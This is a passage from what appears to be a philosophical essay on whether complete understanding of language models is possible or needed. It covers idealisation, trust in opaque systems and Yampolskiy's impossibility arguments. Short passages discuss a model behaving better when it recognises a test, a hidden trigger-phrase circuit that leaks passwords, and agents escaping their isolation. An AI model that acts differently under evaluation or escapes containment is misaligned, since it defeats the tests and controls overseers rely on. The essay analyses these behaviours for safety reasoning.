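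On Kelp's account, AI developers shouldn't be criticised for falling short of complete understanding, since everyone does. They should be judged on whether they understand their models well enough for what they are doing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can use a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. Neel Nanda, who worked out how the small network adds numbers modulo 113, told Wiblin in 2025 that he no longer saw a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, but he thought partial understanding could still be useful.

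A weakness of the idea of degrees is that it needs a measure of how close someone is to the limit. An auditor might explain 99% of a model's circuits, while the remaining 1% activate only when a certain phrase appears and make the model leak passwords. A simple count would put her very close to complete understanding, even though she had missed what she was looking for.

Other philosophers doubt that understanding has to get closer to the truth at all. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin argues that science relies on "felicitous falsehoods", idealisations that are strictly false but help people grasp what matters. The ideal gas law is a familiar case:

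pressure × volume = number of molecules × constant × temperature

The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, which is false. But it is accurate to within about 0.1% for air at ordinary pressure, and adding the true size of every molecule would make it harder to see why heating a sealed can raises the pressure.

Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its typical consequences without doing an exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as tiny moving balls can see at once that faster balls will hit the walls harder.

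The persona account of emergent misalignment does quite well on this test. Anyone who accepts it would expect training on bad medical advice to affect what a model says about money, even though nobody thinks a network literally contains a cast of characters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not count the account as a mechanistic explanation, because they think such an explanation must refer to things that really exist inside the network. But they accept that looser explanations can give useful rules of thumb.

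However, physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails. At several hundred times atmospheric pressure, where the size of the molecules matters, they use a different equation. Researchers have useful simplifications of language models too, but they usually don't know where these stop being accurate, and may find out only when a new model behaves differently.

### The objection that the standard proves too much

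If our incomplete understanding of language models were a good reason to expect extraordinary abilities from them, or to refuse to use them, it would also be a good reason to worry about aspirin, airliners and our colleagues. The table roughly rates each by the five meanings.

| Meaning of "complete" | Language model | Airliner | Drug in a patient | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know every part | Yes | Nearly | No | No |
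| Reproduce its behaviour exactly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Explain each thing it does | Seldom | Usually | Sometimes | Often, but perhaps wrongly |
| Predict everything it will do | No | No | No | No |
| Rule out one kind of behaviour | Seldom | Often, within set limits | Seldom | Seldom |

Nothing in the table meets all five, which supports Position B. But the language model does best in the rows that matter least to its users. The airliner is the only one of the four that people can both explain fairly well and trust to avoid particular failures, so it is a poor example of something people use without understanding.

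John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argued in *Philosophy & Technology* that people apply a double standard. When a judge explains a sentence, we accept reasons stated in terms of her beliefs and goals, without asking which of her neurons fired. Zerilli and colleagues think we should generally accept the same kind of explanation from algorithms, and that demanding more would hold machines to a standard that human decision-makers can't meet.

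People's explanations of their own behavior can be wrong. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. They showed a snowy scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left, which controlled speech. His left hand chose a picture of a shovel, to go with the snow. When asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, and it came up with a sensible-sounding reason.

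The comparison with people has limits, though. We have lived among humans all our lives and know a good deal about how they fail, including when they are likely to lie. A judge's odd prejudice also affects only the cases she hears, whereas a fault in a language model affects every organisation that uses it. So it can be reasonable to ask a model for a better explanation than anyone would ask of a judge.

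In a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, Alex John London argues that doctors often know too little about causes for an explanation to be worth much, and that careful testing of a treatment's effects is a better reason to trust it. Aspirin is one of his examples. A good explanation can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with sudden death, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. When researchers ran a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

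Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the argument to computers in "Grounds for Trust" (2018). They accept that some simulations are essentially opaque, but say that people can be justified in believing the results without following every step, if the process that produces them is reliable. Most people justify trusting a weather forecast this way. To judge whether a process is reliable, people can check the program, compare its results with the world, and see whether the results survive small changes in the assumptions. They can also draw on the track record of similar methods and on expert judgement.

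### Three replies

The first reply is that a group can understand something that no member understands alone. No engineer understands a whole airliner, but someone understands each part, and the designers have specified how the parts should fit together. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* links Humphreys's problem to Charles Babbage and Adam Smith. Babbage admired a French project of the 1790s in which a few leading mathematicians chose formulas, a second group turned them into simple steps, and 60 to 80 workers did the additions and subtractions. Most of the workers knew no other mathematics, and the leading mathematicians did none of the sums, but together the three groups understood the tables they produced.

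This reply works only if people can divide the thing into parts. Creel quotes Humphreys's requirement that a transparent model should break down into steps that are acceptable "both individually and in combination with others". Even programs written by people can fail to meet it. Climate models, for example, contain many "kludges", local fixes that programmers added because they worked, not for scientific reasons. Language models are worse, because although their developers have experts on chips, data and training, the learned algorithm has no comparable parts for people to specialise in. When researchers remove one component, others may perform its function. The reply therefore answers the airliner example well but the drug example less well, because doctors and chemists don't fully understand an anaesthetic even between them.

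Secondly, tests establish reliability only for the conditions they cover. Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, p is about 0.03%. That figure assumes future cases will resemble the tests. A doctor who tested a drug on adults has learned much less about how it affects babies. Similarly, users constantly give language models tasks that nobody tried in testing. An explanation can show which differences from the tests matter. If doctors know that the liver breaks down a drug, they know to be careful with patients who have liver disease, even if no such patient was in the trial.

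The third reply is specific to systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real cases of some kind. If it can't tell tests from real cases, its chance of getting through 100 tests without misbehaving is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰), so a clean result is strong evidence that a model misbehaves less often than that. Now suppose the model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of tests, so its chance of a clean result rises to 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰), and that result is very weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

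Neither London nor Durán and Formanek had such systems in mind. Their argument depends on evidence of reliability that the tested system can't distort, and drugs and weather models can't distort it because they don't react to being studied. However, this reply doesn't require complete understanding, only knowledge of whether a model recognised a test and whether that changed what it did. Anthropic obtained this kind of partial knowledge.

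### Claims that understanding is impossible

Some people think complete understanding of advanced AI is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that for certain decisions made by superintelligent systems, no explanation could be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that no human could completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions by these systems. He grants that people can explain a simple program that does one narrow job.

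His main example is a neural network that approves mortgages using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and all the network's weights is exact but useless. If the explanation gives only the two most important facts, it is clear but inaccurate, since the other 98 also contributed. He concludes that no explanation can be both accurate and understandable unless it is trivial.

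This is too strong, because it assumes that an accurate explanation has to reproduce the whole decision. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that she would have got the mortgage if her debts had been £2,000 lower and everything else had been the same. The lender can check this by running the network again with that one change. If the network approves her, the explanation is exactly true, and she can understand it. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that many such statements may be true at once, so a lender could mention her debts but not her postcode. That is a good reason to let an outsider choose which changes to try.

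Yampolskiy supports his claims with several results from mathematics and computer science. One is about compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model, he argues, and some information can't be shortened without loss. There are 2ᴺ sequences of N zeros and ones, but the number of shorter sequences is only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1

so no method can give every sequence its own shorter description. With three digits, for example, there are eight sequences and only seven shorter ones (counting the empty one).

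The proof is correct, but it shows only that some sequences, those without any pattern, are incompressible. A network that performs well on new examples has picked up patterns, so it is not a typical sequence. That is why Nanda and colleagues could describe their modular-addition network so briefly. Yampolskiy acknowledges that an AI could stick to decisions it can explain, but says it would then sometimes have to reject the best one. He may well be right, but the theorem doesn't show how much worse its decisions would be, and a hospital might gladly accept a slightly less accurate system that its doctors could check.

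Yampolskiy also uses Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about, which greatly weakens the argument. Also, a decision that a computer has already made is the result of a finite calculation, so writing out the steps proves that the program gives that output. Limits like Gödel's apply to statements about infinitely many cases, such as "this program will never do X on any input".

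Another argument is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it could never fully understand a mind with many more. This wrongly assumes that understanding something requires a separate mental state for each of its states. A counter with 300 binary digits has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a child can understand how it works. Yampolskiy also compares people to simple machines that can't recognise patterns more complex machines can, but he says that with infinite time people would be in the same class as the machines they are trying to understand. The remaining claim is that people lack the time and memory, which may be true but doesn't follow from a theorem.

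His most persuasive argument is informal. Adults tell small children that babies come from a seed and an egg because the children couldn't follow the biology, and a superintelligence might have to simplify things for us in the same way. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ of 250 would be out of reach, since nobody has ever scored so high. The number is weak support for his argument because IQ scores rank people against each other. A score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average, which the bell curve predicts for fewer than one person in 10²², so no one knows what it would mean. People also don't have to rely on their unaided minds. About 100 mathematicians produced the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to many thousands of pages that few of them, if any, had read in full.

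In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible": proved impossible from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". The comparison with children belongs to the second kind. Such judgements have a mixed record. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalled in 2025 that for decades most people had assumed nobody could understand neural networks at all. Researchers now understand some small ones well and can follow a few steps of reasoning in large ones.

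### Too much detail for one mind

A commenter on Gao's post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raises a more practical objection. The commenter argues that full understanding is unattainable if it means that some particular person could answer any question about an AI system, because the world is very detailed, AI systems take in much of that detail, and no human can hold it all.

The commenter argues that even if the person looked up the relevant details for each question, she would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network undermined her answer. If she says that a model refuses to give out passwords because of a certain circuit, she has to rule out a second circuit anywhere in the network that overrides it. She could settle for a strong argument instead of a proof, but in practice components that compensate for each other make even that difficult. The commenter also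 doubts that anyone should still call settling for a strong argument the ambitious approach.

Gao had already admitted in the post that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. He compares this to AGI, which is also hard to define, although researchers have clearly made progress towards it. This is a fair defence of the research, since people can measure improvement without agreeing on the end point, but it doesn't answer the objection that one person could never hold all the details in mind. A mathematician who commented on the same post suggests that researchers might explain a model's behaviour on each small region of its data without having any explanation that covers all the regions. Similarly, every page of an atlas can be an almost accurate flat map, but no single flat map can show the whole globe without distortion.

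Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view as a working assumption. Their strong principle of explanatory optimism is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable kind, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version is that humans can understand most of it. They draw an analogy with the theory of computation, where any general-purpose computer can do what any other can, given enough time and memory. Perhaps, similarly, any mind that can explain things well enough can understand any other mind of the same class.

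They have not yet defined that class. They use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a system's behaviour but that no human could grasp even with help. The principle would fail if AI systems relied on such concepts. There is a little evidence that some unfamiliar concepts are not alien. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would play. But the study was tiny, the grandmasters were among the best players alive, and chess is a narrow domain with clear rules.

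Explanatory optimism and the commenter's objection could both be correct. Perhaps people can understand any part of a model if they work at it, but a model has so many parts that nobody will ever understand them all or show that they have missed nothing important. In that case a person could find out why a model gave a particular answer but couldn't guarantee that it would never do something terrible. People can learn how much of a real language model they are able to explain only by trying, because neither the mathematics Yampolskiy cites nor the conjecture of Ayonrinde and Jaburi shows this.

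### Three questions about one model

Suppose a company uses a language model to pay its suppliers. The model rejects a £4,800 invoice from a regular supplier, and the finance director has three questions.

She first asks why the model refused to pay. Her staff rerun the invoice, changing one detail at a time, and the model pays when they restore the supplier's old bank account number. They could also look inside the model to check that features connected with fraud became active when it read the new number. They need to know only about one input and a few variations on it. For most business purposes that is enough, even though they could not explain the model's other calculations.

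Then she asks whether the model will ever pay an account that isn't on the approved list. Explaining one refusal can't answer this, because the question covers every possible invoice. If the model distinguishes 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 500 tokens, so nobody can try them all. By the formula above, 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%, or 300 wrong payments in a million. A fraudster's invoice may also look quite unlike anything in the tests. A complete understanding of the model could answer the question, but the company can more easily write a short ordinary program that blocks any payment to an account not on the list. Then the answer is no, provided the program is correct and the model can't change the list or get round the check. The condition about the model matters because OpenAI's agents did find a way out of their isolation.

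Finally, she asks whether next year's model could plan and carry out a fraud by itself. Understanding the present model completely would not answer this question, because next year's model will have different parameters, which don't exist yet. She would need to know what the next round of training will produce.

The network that adds modulo 113 shows how large the difference can be. Early in its training, a complete description of the network would have been a table of memorised answers, with no sign of the trigonometry it used later. To predict that change, a researcher would also have needed to know that the training penalised large parameters, which that description would not have included.

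The researcher could have predicted the change by simulating the rest of the training, but that amounts to building the later network and looking at it. For a commercial model, the simulation would cost as much as the real training, and the developers would need to have chosen the data, size and methods in advance.

Complete understanding of a present model would still help with the third question. It might reveal an ability that had partly formed, as the early components in Howe's experiments did. It might show that the model's method would fail on harder problems, although a larger model might learn a different method. If researchers understood many models completely, they might also discover general laws about what training produces. Carnot discovered a law of this kind, his limit on engines, by asking what all heat engines have in common, and a perfect description of a single Newcomen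 engine would not have contained it.

Pointing out that complete understanding is an unreasonable standard therefore only partly answers Position A. To overcome Position A's third step, researchers would need a reliable theory of how training produces abilities, though they would not need to explain every output of a model.
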